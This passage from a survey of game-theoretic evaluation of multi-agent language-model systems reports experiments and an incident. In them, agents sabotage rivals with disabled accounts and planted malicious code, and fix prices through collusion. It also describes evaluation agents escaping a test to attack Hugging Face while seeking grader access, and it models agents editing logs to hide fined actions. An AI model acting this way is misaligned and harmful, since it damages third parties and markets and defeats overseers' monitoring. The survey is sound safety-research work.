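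Newer models appear harder to exploit and more inclined to exploit others. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) has language models act as customers and suppliers under a written contract. When the other side broke the contract immediately, the models retaliated in at least 89.5% of those games. They also often broke the contract when the other side kept to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, as a customer, did so in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived.

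## Simulating groups of agents without a fixed payoff table

The tests in the last section gave models a short list of actions with known payoffs. Deployed agents have far more options, including messaging one another, writing software, proposing deals and deleting each other's files. An *open simulation* gives a group of agents a task and this kind of freedom, and the analyst then searches the records for failures. It can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to put in a payoff table but, like those tests, it does not show whether the behaviour is stable.

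### Choosing the group and the comparison

The analyst has to choose how many agents to include, whether they run on the same base model, how they can communicate, what each one knows that the others don't, and whether their goals agree. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, points out that agents with the same model, prompt or source of evidence tend to behave alike. Agreement among ten such agents may therefore provide little more evidence than the opinion of one.

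A failure in a group may come from the individual agents or from their interaction. To tell which, the analyst can give the same task to agents that cannot affect one another. If the failure is just as common, it comes from the individual agents. If it becomes rarer, interaction was making it more common, and if it disappears, interaction was causing it. Collusion needs a different comparison, because it requires a second party. One option is to keep the rival but tell the agents that only the current round counts, which removes the reason to collude.

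### Searching, coding and sharing facts

Anthropic's experiments of August 2026 used several Claude models, including versions of Sonnet, Opus and Mythos. In the first experiment, 45 agents with identical prompts looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (chunks of text). Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 flaws while generating 6.5 million tokens.

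The group found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents. But it could search anywhere, and about half of its findings were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of talking from the benefit of choosing where to look. Testing a group that could search anywhere but had no forum would have separated them. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, which is a good reason to run both.

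The second experiment gave agents a programming task, in which they depend on one another's work, unlike when they search for flaws. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared repository. Groups of 80 submitted 876 code changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files, so merges alone are not a reliable measure of cooperation. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

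Another experiment tested whether groups can combine scattered information. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Over 400 runs per model, Mythos 5 groups voted for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choice. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the failure comes from splitting the facts among a group. Anthropic compares this failure to that of human groups, in which people often don't mention what only they know, or don't insist on it once others seem to agree.

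A related test measured the opposite fault, trusting too easily. An agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate rose across runs, Mythos 5's accuracy held near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to 62%. Making a model generally more sceptical might help here, but would probably worsen the problem of scattered facts.

### Conflicting instructions

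The most destructive failures came from an experiment in which three copies of a model had to rewrite the same server program, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's.

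Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled. Mythos agents sometimes won by force before reversing it and making peace, so more capable models were not simply more peaceful. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the programming languages. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

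### Failures that come from similarity

Anthropic attributes another set of failures to agents being too similar. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, all the agents adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. Agents that shared a job queue each sent it up to 30 automatic requests a second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

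Anthropic also puts price-fixing in this group. Three to eight sellers with identical costs competed for customers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The price matching mentioned in the first section happened without a private channel, through a public listings board.

The sabotage and the failure to combine facts have causes other than the agents' similarity, although copies that all escalate may have made the sabotage worse. It is less clear whether similarity caused the price-fixing. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with different kinds of seller, as economists have done. Matching prices don't prove collusion either, because sellers with identical costs would also match prices if they competed as hard as possible, but at a level close to cost.

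### Price collusion by language models

Economists already knew that Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error algorithm, could learn to keep prices high after long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that GPT-4 could do this quickly and without training in pricing. Two GPT-4 sellers set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote plans for its next turn. The researchers prompted each seller to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation.

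Researchers usually place the resulting price $p$ on a scale between two benchmarks,

$$\text{price index} = \frac{p - p^N}{p^M - p^N},$$

where $p^N$ is the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium of a single round) and $p^M$ is the price that a monopolist owning both firms would charge. Fish and colleagues ran two prompts 21 times each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. A prompt that stressed profit brought profits close to the monopoly level. One that mentioned that undercutting a competitor sells more led to lower prices.

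The study tested whether the written plans mattered by resetting the simulation at various points and replacing an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up. A sentence about undercutting lowered them by about as much, so the effect did not come only from erasing the old plans. A later version of the study also found high prices with GPT-5.2.

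Sellers can also collude by dividing markets between them, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose quantities of several goods instead of prices. A survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), reports that sellers in a simulated auction colluded much more when they could exchange messages. Regulatory oversight reduced collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its rivals in a vending-machine test, as *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts.

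In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well high prices survive when sellers differ. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and the "patient" ones were instructed to value future profits.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one concerned only with the present | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to past prices | 7% |
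| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals and information weakened collusion much more than a difference in model size. When the models differed in size, the larger one tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. Both were versions of DeepSeek-R1, so this result is weak evidence about models from different developers.

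Even two copies of one model may compete on price if they are given less information. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deploying a pricing agent. Agents that set a price every round, with the full history of both sellers' prices, kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw summaries of their own results, and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. Prices stayed high when only the form of the answer changed. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects, though single runs varied widely.

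### Telling collusion from ordinary high prices

A cartel lasts only if members that cheat are punished. High prices can result from collusion, but they can also arise because agents misjudge demand, fixate on a number in the prompt or face little competition. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found signs of tacit collusion (collusion without an agreement) in two simulated markets. Prices in a third were also above the competitive level, probably because of market power.

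Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, including the agents' notes and the random draws to come. In the copy, they forced seller $i$ to cut its price for one round, and then compared what its rival $j$ did next in the two versions. With primes for prices in the copy, the rival's response is

$$\text{response} = \frac{p_j - p'_j}{p_i - p'_i}.$$

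Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the copy forces one down to 1.63. If the rival then also charges 1.63, its response is 1. A seller that cares only about its current profit would follow 29% to 44% of a cut, so some response is normal. Tran and Yu count a market as collusive if the response is larger than that and the seller that cut its price ends up worse off. The second condition is a partial check on regret, since it measures what a seller gains from one particular deviation once the rival has reacted.

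A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained to set prices against one of two rivals. The first agent's rival copied its last price, and the second agent's rival cheated by undercutting it. When paired with copies of themselves, both agents charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. When one seller cut its price by 10%, copies of the first agent did not respond, and the cut raised the seller's profit by 0.39 of a competitive round's profit. Copies of the second agent matched the cut in full, and the seller lost 0.18 of a competitive round's profit. Only the second pair was enforcing its high prices, and only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced such a pair.

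Agents that had prompts but no such training rarely punished anyone. In the pricing game, only one of nine did so, GPT-5.2, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. For six of seven other set-ups, the price index changed when Tran and Yu multiplied the currency by ten, which suggests that the agents were reacting to the size of the numbers. Tran and Yu also found that the price set by an agent that cared only about the current round, and so had no reason to punish, tended to follow its rival's last price. This weakens one piece of evidence from Fish and colleagues, who found the same pattern among their sellers and read it as a sign of reward and punishment.

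Keppo and colleagues argue that researchers should measure prices, because consumers pay them whatever the cause. Prices are the right measure of harm, but high prices are less likely to last if nobody enforces them. Reading the agents' reasoning won't settle whether sellers enforce high prices, since most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. The cloning test requires a market that can be copied, and a one-round price cut won't expose a seller that punishes only persistent undercutting.

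### Forecasting how far a minority can sway a group

The experiments above detect failures after they happen. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tried to predict a failure from logs of normal operation. Twelve copies of Llama-3.1-8B met in random pairs and chose whether to escalate a security alert to a human or dismiss it, without seeing each other's current choice. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, matching earned 100 points and differing lost 50. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the experimenters replaced some of the agents with adversaries that always chose to dismiss.

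Testing agents individually would have poorly predicted their behaviour in a group. An isolated agent dismissed two similar alerts with probabilities of 0.39 and 0.34. In a group without adversaries, the gap between the two probabilities grew from about 0.04 to 0.28, and the alert that had been dismissed more often was now dismissed less often.

The forecast has three steps.

1. From the logs of 12 runs without adversaries, estimate $g(d)$, the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when $d$ of the five partners it remembers did so.
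2. Suppose $k$ of the $N$ agents are adversaries and the honest agents dismiss at rate $m$. The chance that a remembered partner dismissed is then about
$$\phi = \frac{(N-k)m + k}{N}.$$
3. Treat the five memories as independent, and find the rate $m^*$ that reproduces itself:
$$m^* = \sum_{d=0}^{5} \binom{5}{d} \phi^d (1-\phi)^{5-d} g(d), \quad \text{with } \phi \text{ calculated at } m = m^*.$$

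With four adversaries, $m^*$ is 0.654. Honest agents then remember their partners dismissing about 77% of the time, and $g$ gives a dismissal rate of 65.4% for agents with such memories. Magistrali and Shani fixed their forecasts before running the attacks, although they had chosen the type of model partly from results for neighbouring numbers of adversaries.

| Adversaries among 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate | Observed rate, four runs | Error |
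|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 | 0.005 |

The average error was 0.0058. The preset target, an error within 0.05, was too easy, because guessing 0.65 every time would also have met it. That guess would have had an average error of 0.029, five times as large, so using the logs did make the forecasts more accurate. Forecasts for groups of up to 48 agents were also within 0.05, though they tended to be slightly too high.

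The fitted curve has only one self-reproducing rate for each number of adversaries, so it predicts that a group will recover once the adversaries are gone. Average behaviour did move back towards its original level, even after 30 rounds of pressure. However, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a second stable state.

The alert in the main forecasts was borderline, so dismissing it was not clearly wrong. All the groups used the same small model, instructed to conform, and responses from three other model families to these alerts varied too little to test the method. The forecast also uses only the number of dismissals, not the agents' arguments, and it overestimated how often honest agents would dismiss alerts when they could read one another's reasons.

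### Turning an open simulation into a game

An analyst who has found an interesting behaviour can build an empirical game around it, starting by grouping the agents' actions into strategies. *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) extracts profiles of opponents from 298,357 logged games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* trains a classifier on artificial games between four known strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move, and applies it to language models' games. The classifier divides its confidence among those four, so it can't recognise any other strategy.

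The analyst must be able to rerun each strategy. A strategy can be the original agent, with its model and prompt, or a program that imitates it with less computation. Bichler and colleagues wrote such a program for their agents that saw only summaries. It keeps most of its previous price distribution, favours recently profitable prices and raises prices cautiously. When it replaced the agent in 70 games not used to fit it, its final prices were closer to the agent's than those of any alternative they tried. The program doesn't explain the behaviour of agents that saw full price histories, which seemed to reason about their rival's reactions.

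Finally, the analyst runs the strategies against one another and solves the resulting payoff table. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) does this for pricing strategies, simulating every pair repeatedly from different starting states. Taking payoffs straight from the logs would be less work, but many pairings may never have occurred, and payoffs from the rest may be as hard to interpret as those from the scam calls.

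The game shows whether anyone would gain by switching. Bichler and colleagues' high-pricing agents did well against copies of themselves, but an algorithm that learned from its rival's prices priced slightly below one of them and took 71% of the profits over 300 rounds, which could lead a seller to switch to it. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) treats the settings of pricing algorithms as strategies and finds that prices somewhat above the competitive level survive at equilibrium. Stronger collusion probably requires the designers to coordinate their settings. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) treats the choice of model as the strategy and accounts for the cost of running it, as a buyer would.

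Suppose the analyst lets two copies of a model talk and work freely in the repository, and they divide the files between them, a strategy we can call Split. Each copy scores 7, better than the 6 from Waiting, and the logs show no conflict. The analyst then pairs Split with Force, and the agent that Forces scores 8 by overwriting files the other had claimed. Split/Split is therefore not an equilibrium, because a user could gain 1 by switching their agent from Split to Force.

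A few dozen sessions might be enough to notice Split. Testing whether an agent would gain by switching from Split to Wait, Force or Reciprocate takes four profiles, and keeping payoff errors below 0.25 would require over 16,000 sessions under Hoeffding's bound. For Anthropic's sabotage experiment, the difficulty would be the length of each episode. If three agents can each use force, give way or seek a truce, there are ten distinct profiles, and running 120 four-hour episodes of each would take 4,800 hours. The results would show whether an agent that uses force gets its way among agents that seek a truce. If it does, users who choose agents based on finished work may favour it.

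Imitation programs reduce the computation needed, but they can copy only the behaviour in the logs. If two copies of an agent always keep to the division of files, their logs don't show how either would respond if the other broke it. Anyone writing a program from those logs would have to guess the response, and that guess would determine whether Forcing is advantageous. For that pairing, at least, the analyst has to run the original agent.

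## Testing changes to the rules

An analyst who finds a harmful equilibrium will usually want to know whether a different rule would remove it. To find out, the analyst can use *empirical mechanism design*, which involves building and solving an empirical game for each version of the rules.

1. Choose a setting for the rule, such as the size of a fine.
2. Simulate the strategy profiles under that setting, and estimate payoffs and harm.
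3. Find the equilibria of the new game.
4. Record the harm at each equilibrium, and compare it with the harm under other settings.

Write $\theta$ for the setting, $E(\theta)$ for the equilibria it leads to and $H$ for harm. A cautious designer chooses the setting whose worst equilibrium does the least harm:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\sigma \in E(\theta)} H(\sigma, \theta).$$

The third step is easy to skip, but it matters because a rule change is meant to alter how agents behave. An analyst who only replays logs from the old rules to work out what everyone would have earned under the new ones may miss that change in behaviour.

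### A fine for Forcing

Suppose the company fines an agent $f$ points each time it Forces a change through. The table gives the row agent's payoff per merge.

| | Against Wait | Against Force |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 6 | 2 |
| **Force** | $8 - f$ | $3 - f$ |

If the fine is below 1, Forcing still has the higher payoff whatever the other agent does, so the agents pay the fine and keep Forcing. If it is above 2, Waiting always has the higher payoff, which solves the problem. If it is between 1 and 2, the game becomes Chicken, and each agent's best response is to do the opposite of the other.

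In a population where a share $x$ of agents Wait, Waiting earns $2 + 4x$ and Forcing earns $3 + 5x - f$. The two payoffs are equal when $x = f - 1$, so at a fine of $f = 1.5$ half the population still Forces. Replicator dynamics lead to this split from any mixed start, because Forcing earns more than Waiting when over half the agents Wait and less when under half do. At this split, agents earn 4 on average, and both agents Force in a quarter of repositories.

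Replaying old logs would miss all of this. Both agents Force on every merge in the logs from before the fine, so a replay just deducts the fine from each score and shows no less Forcing. It would show no reduction even for a fine of 2.5, which would actually end Forcing.

Always-Wait and always-Force are fixed rules, so the fine doesn't change how they act. The analyst can calculate their new payoffs from the old runs by counting how often each agent Forced, then solve the game again. A language model that reads about the fine in its instructions may behave differently, and in that case the analyst also needs new runs.

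Suppose the company notices only half of all Forces and charges 3 for each one it notices. The expected fine is 1.5, so if agents maximise their average payoff, half of them Force, as before. A simulation that assumed perfect detection would have predicted that none of them Force. But language models don't always respond to averages. In the shared-pool games run by Huynh and colleagues, most models contributed about the same amount whatever the risk of loss. This fine is more likely to have the same effect as the earlier one if users compare agents' scores over many sessions and keep the better agents.

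A fine can also discourage retaliation. Reciprocate Waits first and then copies the other agent's last move. Against an agent that always Forces, it therefore Forces nine times in a session and pays the fine each time. A fine of 1.5 lowers its average payoff against that agent from 2.9 to 1.55, below the 2 that Wait earns. As long as a few agents Force, users gain by switching from Reciprocate to Wait. Once more than eight-ninths of the population Waits and the rest Reciprocates, Forcing becomes advantageous again, and the population moves toward the half-and-half mixture.

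Any fine between 1 and 2 has this effect, because it is too small to stop Forcing but large enough to make retaliation a losing move. A fine of 1.5 could make things worse in a population that was already Reciprocating, even though it looks like a clear improvement when the table includes only Wait and Force. The company could avoid this problem by setting the fine above 2, or by fining only the agent that Forces first.

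### Storage costs in a supply-chain tournament

*Empirical Mechanism Design* (Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2006) was the first study presented under that name. It examined the supply-chain game from the Trading Agent Competition. In the game's first tournament, the trading programs bought far too many supplies at the start. The designers changed several rules to discourage this, but the hoarding continued.

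Vorobeychik and co-authors examined whether charging more for storage would have worked. They estimated and solved a separate game for each of five storage costs. Higher costs reduced hoarding at equilibrium, but Wellman and colleagues report that no cost in the range considered reasonable was high enough to solve the problem. According to *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025), none of the five deterred early buying without sacrificing profitability.

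This negative result is useful because it suggests that the designers needed a different kind of rule, not a higher setting of the same one. It also implies that hoarding is stable, though a strategy missing from the game could overturn that conclusion. Real entrants kept hoarding after the rules changed in the tournament, which provides some reassurance.

Later studies used the same approach to choose reserve prices in advertising auctions and how often a market matches its orders. The work increases with the number of settings. Jordan and co-authors solved 14 games for their advertising study. If each setting in the repository needed its own 3,048 sessions, 14 settings would take over 42,000. Researchers have therefore used optimisation methods that choose the next setting to try based on earlier results, though they must still find an approximate equilibrium for each setting they try.

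### Four dilemmas and four ways to support cooperation

GT-HarmBench tested mechanisms by adding a sentence or two to a story. *CoopEval*, published in April 2026, builds them into the game and enforces them. It covers four social dilemmas.

| Dilemma | What the players choose | All cooperate | All defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | whether to cooperate | 2 each | 1 each |
| Traveler's Dilemma | two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5; the cheaper one earns its price plus 2, the other earns that same price minus 2 | 5 each | 2 each |
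| Trust Game | one player decides whether to invest more; the other, whose business quadruples the money, decides whether to share it | 10 each | 4 each |
| Public Goods | three players decide whether to pay into a pool that grows by half and is split equally | 1.5 each | 1 each |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, undercutting lowers the price one step at a time. When both sellers charge 5, one can earn 6 by charging 4. When both charge 4, one can earn 5 by charging 3, and so on until both charge 2.

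The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every match-up three times, collecting over 50,000 decisions. Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, and only GPT-4o often cooperated.

Under each mechanism, players can still act as they would have without it. The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates how each mechanism can make cooperation worthwhile. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0.

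- **Repetition.** After every round there is an 80% chance of another with the same partner. Cooperating throughout is worth $2/(1-0.8) = 10$ on average. Defecting against a partner who then defects forever is worth $3 + 0.8/(1-0.8) = 7$.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see what the new partner did in its last three rounds. In a second version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
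- **Mediation.** Players may let a mediator choose for them, and they know its plan in advance. Suppose it cooperates if both delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating then never pays less than defecting, and it pays 2 instead of 1 when the other player also delegates.
- **Contracts.** Players may agree to payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 1.5, defecting on a cooperator earns 1.5, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

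For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, the models voted on the proposals, and the one with the most approvals took effect. The models then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or, in the case of contracts, whether to sign.

*CoopEval* proves that all four mechanisms can support cooperation at equilibrium, though the first two require the game to be likely enough to continue. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so the theory can't predict which outcome will occur. In the experiments, results differed widely between mechanisms. The next table shows payoffs averaged over the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

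| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best among mixed models, followed by mediation and repetition, although the margins of error overlap. After 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics, those three mechanisms were practically tied. Selection made cooperation rarer without a mechanism and nearly universal with one. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a good mediator was available, which explains much of the initial gap between mediation and contracts. As selection removed such models, the gap closed. (The researchers left reputation out of this step because its constantly changing partners don't yield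 a payoff table of one model against another.)

Selection also changed the ranking of the models. In the Public Goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B came second when all six models were equally common and second-last after selection. Across all four dilemmas with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from fifth to fourth, overtaking Qwen3-30B. Gemini without reasoning stayed first, but its score fell from 1.14 to 1.00. A score above 1 is more than a player gets when everyone cooperates, so Gemini had been gaining at the expense of weaker or more generous players, and selection left fewer of those players.

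The near-perfect scores after selection need some caution, because replicator dynamics can only change the shares of these six models, which started out equal. Nobody searched for a prompt or a specially trained model that could exploit a contract, and a population that began with more defectors might have reached a different outcome.

A mechanism such as reputation can be sound in theory and still do little for the agents that use it. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. They also cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, even though they then had less reason to protect their reputations. The proof that reputation can work relies on players doing the opposite in both cases.

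When the agents designed the mechanism themselves, 94% of the contracts they proposed in the Public Goods game made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. However, *CoopEval* warns that agents could also use such mechanisms to collude.

### A mean-field model of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 684 of them joined the attack. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models an agent's decision to join.

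By then, the agents on the board could produce a correct answer to any of their tasks without solving it. They expected the grader to check how they got the answer and to fail them for it. The published description of the benchmark includes such a check, but the grader OpenAI was running did not. The attack therefore did not improve the agents' scores.

A *mean-field game* is a model of a very large number of interchangeable players, each too small to affect the whole. Each player responds only to totals, such as the number of agents attacking, and not to particular opponents. At equilibrium, the players' best responses to the totals they expect produce those same totals. Magistrali and Shani's forecasts of dismissed alerts also rely on a rate that the agents' responses reproduce, but they measured those responses from logs, while Graber derives them from payoffs.

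The model has six main quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\pi$ | the probability, in the agents' view, that the grader checks how they got their answers |
| $\psi$ | how quickly an attacker can expect to fix its own record |
| $a$ | how quickly the attackers together can find a fix that works for everyone |
| $\epsilon$ | how much an agent cares about the benefit to the others |
| $\eta$ | how quickly an attacker expects someone to catch it and score it zero |
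| $M$ | agents on the board at a given time, as a share of all who ever joined it |

Attacking is worthwhile at a given moment if

$$\pi\,(\psi + \epsilon a M) > (1-\pi)\,\eta.$$

The left side is the benefit of attacking when the grader checks, because the agent will then fail unless someone fixes its record. The right side is the loss the agent risks by attacking when the grader doesn't check, because it would otherwise pass. An agent decides whether to attack by adding up the benefit minus the loss over the time it has left.

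Graber proves that nobody attacks unless $\pi$ is above

$$\pi^{**} = \frac{\eta}{\eta + \psi + \epsilon a M_{\max}},$$

where $M_{\max}$ is the highest value of $M$. In the incident it was 0.474, or 572 of 1,206 agents. Take $\psi = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, and suppose there is no shared fix ($a = 0$). Agents then attack only if they think a check is more than 33% likely. If altering the record is ten times slower ($\psi = 0.1$), the threshold rises to 83%.

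### Three ways to prevent the attack

If $\pi = 0$, no agent attacks, whatever the values of $\psi$, $a$, $\epsilon$ and $\eta$. An agent that is certain the grader won't check already expects full marks, so attacking can't improve its score. Graber wants this kind of result from the method, since a designer can rely on it without knowing how capable, cautious or public-spirited the agents are. As a policy, however, setting $\pi = 0$ means announcing that nobody will check for cheating, which defeats much of the purpose of an evaluation.

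Graber prefers to make the record impossible to alter. If $\psi$ and $a$ are both zero and agents see any risk of getting caught, no agent attacks while it is less than certain of a check. The evaluation can still detect cheating, and the guarantee again holds for every kind of agent in the model. Graber concedes that the result is close to true by definition, because attackers in the model can gain only a better record.

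The third option is to raise $\eta$, for example by planting decoy credentials that alert the defenders when anyone uses them. With $\psi = 1$ and no shared fix, $\eta$ has to be at least 1 to stop agents from tampering with a check they think is 50% likely, and at least 9 if they think it is 90% likely. The risk of detection therefore has to be higher when agents think a check is more likely, and the designer has to know something about the agents to set it.

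### Does the model describe what happened?

A designer can't simply set $\pi$, because it is a belief, although Graber calls it a feature of the environment. An announcement that nobody will check works only if the agents trust it. Real agents also have to guess how hard the record is to alter, whereas the agents in the model know. In July, hundreds of real agents attacked because of a false belief about the grader, and a false belief that they could alter a secure log might have the same effect. They would fail to alter the log, but they could still damage someone else's systems in the attempt.

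The model also assumes that agents attack for one reason. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, investigators found that 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for a solution to their task or for records of other attempts. Some agents might want these things even if nobody could alter a record, and the guarantee would not cover those agents.

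Graber tested the model against data on when each agent joined the board and when it attacked. The basic version came close on the share of agents that ever attacked (54%, compared with the actual 57%) and on the hour when attacking became widespread. It missed a 32-hour period in which the share of agents on the board that were attacking stayed at about 22%, and it predicted 309 new attackers in the busiest hour, when there were actually 100. An S-shaped curve with three parameters and no theory behind it fitted the total number of attackers over time better than this model, which has five.

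The fit improved greatly when Graber let beliefs vary between agents and entered the times of six discoveries by the attackers as data. One such version matched five of the six features that Graber had chosen to test, but it still predicted too few attackers near the end. Graber acknowledges that this version, which best explains who joined and when, is not really a game, because it sets $a$ to zero and the agents therefore do not affect one another. They hold different beliefs, and each discovery persuades another group of them to attack.

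The model also can't explain the discoveries, which came from a handful of coordinating agents and others working on their instructions. The central assumption of a mean-field game, that agents are interchangeable, therefore fails for the part of the incident that led to everything else. A good fit also doesn't test the proposed remedies. Nobody has measured the agents' beliefs directly, or rerun the evaluation with a different grader or a log that agents know they can't alter.

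### Moves outside the rules

The argument for changing the environment is strongest when the agents are poorly understood, because a rule applies to every agent that enters, including those from other developers and models released later. *CoopEval*'s contracts worked with models told to be selfish. Graber also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors in which enforcing rules at runtime suppressed collusion, but prohibitions in the prompt did not.

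The guarantee covers only the moves in the model, which is the main argument against relying on it. An agent that can't profit within the rules may find a way around them, and more capable agents are likely to find more ways. According to Graber's summary, Shi, Zhang and Yang found that when a verification procedure conflicted with reward, pairs of agents bypassed it in 94% of runs, and more capable models did so sooner. The July incident began similarly, when agents left a test environment that was supposed to contain them.

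Suppose the company in the running example fines every Force 3 points, which should make all agents Wait. Some agents then discover a strategy called Hide, in which they Force and edit the log that records Forces. Hiding takes extra work worth 0.2 points per merge and reduces the chance of detection to one in three, so the expected loss from Forcing falls from 3 points to 1.2. Because this is below 2, the population settles at 20% of agents Waiting and 80% Forcing in secret. The company's records would show a third of the true number of Forces.

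Raising the fine above 5.4 would remove the agents' incentive to hide. But if they could avoid detection completely, no fine would deter them, and the company would have to put the log out of their reach, much as Graber recommends for evaluations.

To discover Hide before the company adopts the fine, the analyst needs a simulator with a log that agents can edit. The analyst also has to restart the strategy search under the new rule, because agents had no reason to edit the log when Forcing carried no fine.

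## Judging whether a result holds outside the test

An analyst who recommends a fine for Forcing has tested the fine on particular models, with particular prompts, in a simulated repository. More runs would reduce sampling error but couldn't show that agents in the real repository will read the rules the same way, pursue the same payoffs or behave as they did in the test. Simulations of people or trading programs have some of these problems too. Language models bring additional ones, because small changes in wording can change their behaviour, their training data includes much of what people have written about game theory, and they sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

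### Wording and language

The language of a prompt can change how models play a game, even when the rules stay the same. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, groups of three copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large) played a ten-round public goods game in English and in Vietnamese. When the prompt told the players to be cooperative, contribution rates differed by as much as 29 percentage points between the two languages. The gap was widest for GPT-4o and almost zero for Mistral Large.

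The models often reversed their behaviour in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma too. Those that did better in English tended to do worse in Vietnamese, and vice versa. The study is evidence that language matters, but it is unclear which language makes models more cooperative. According to the main text, Vietnamese prompts were among the most likely to produce constant defection, but according to an appendix, English prompts produced the most constant defection and Vietnamese prompts the most unconditional cooperation. The order of the players' names also seemed to matter, as the agent named first in the prompt was more likely to defect throughout.

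A gap of this size would matter in the repository. Suppose an agent Waits 80% of the time with English instructions and 51% with Vietnamese ones. Two agents with English instructions will both Wait on 64% of merges, but two with Vietnamese instructions on only 26%. A company that tested the agents in English would badly overestimate how well they work together for its Vietnamese-speaking staff.

To check whether a result depends on the prompt's wording, the analyst can translate and paraphrase the prompt, rename the players, reorder the options and rerun the same profiles. Running 20 sessions with each of 50 prompts would be more informative than running 1,000 sessions with one prompt, which would sample only one wording. If the equilibrium is the same under every wording, the analyst can report one result with a range of payoffs. If it changes, each combination of model and language should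 count as a separate strategy, because users choose both.

### Mistakes that look like cooperation

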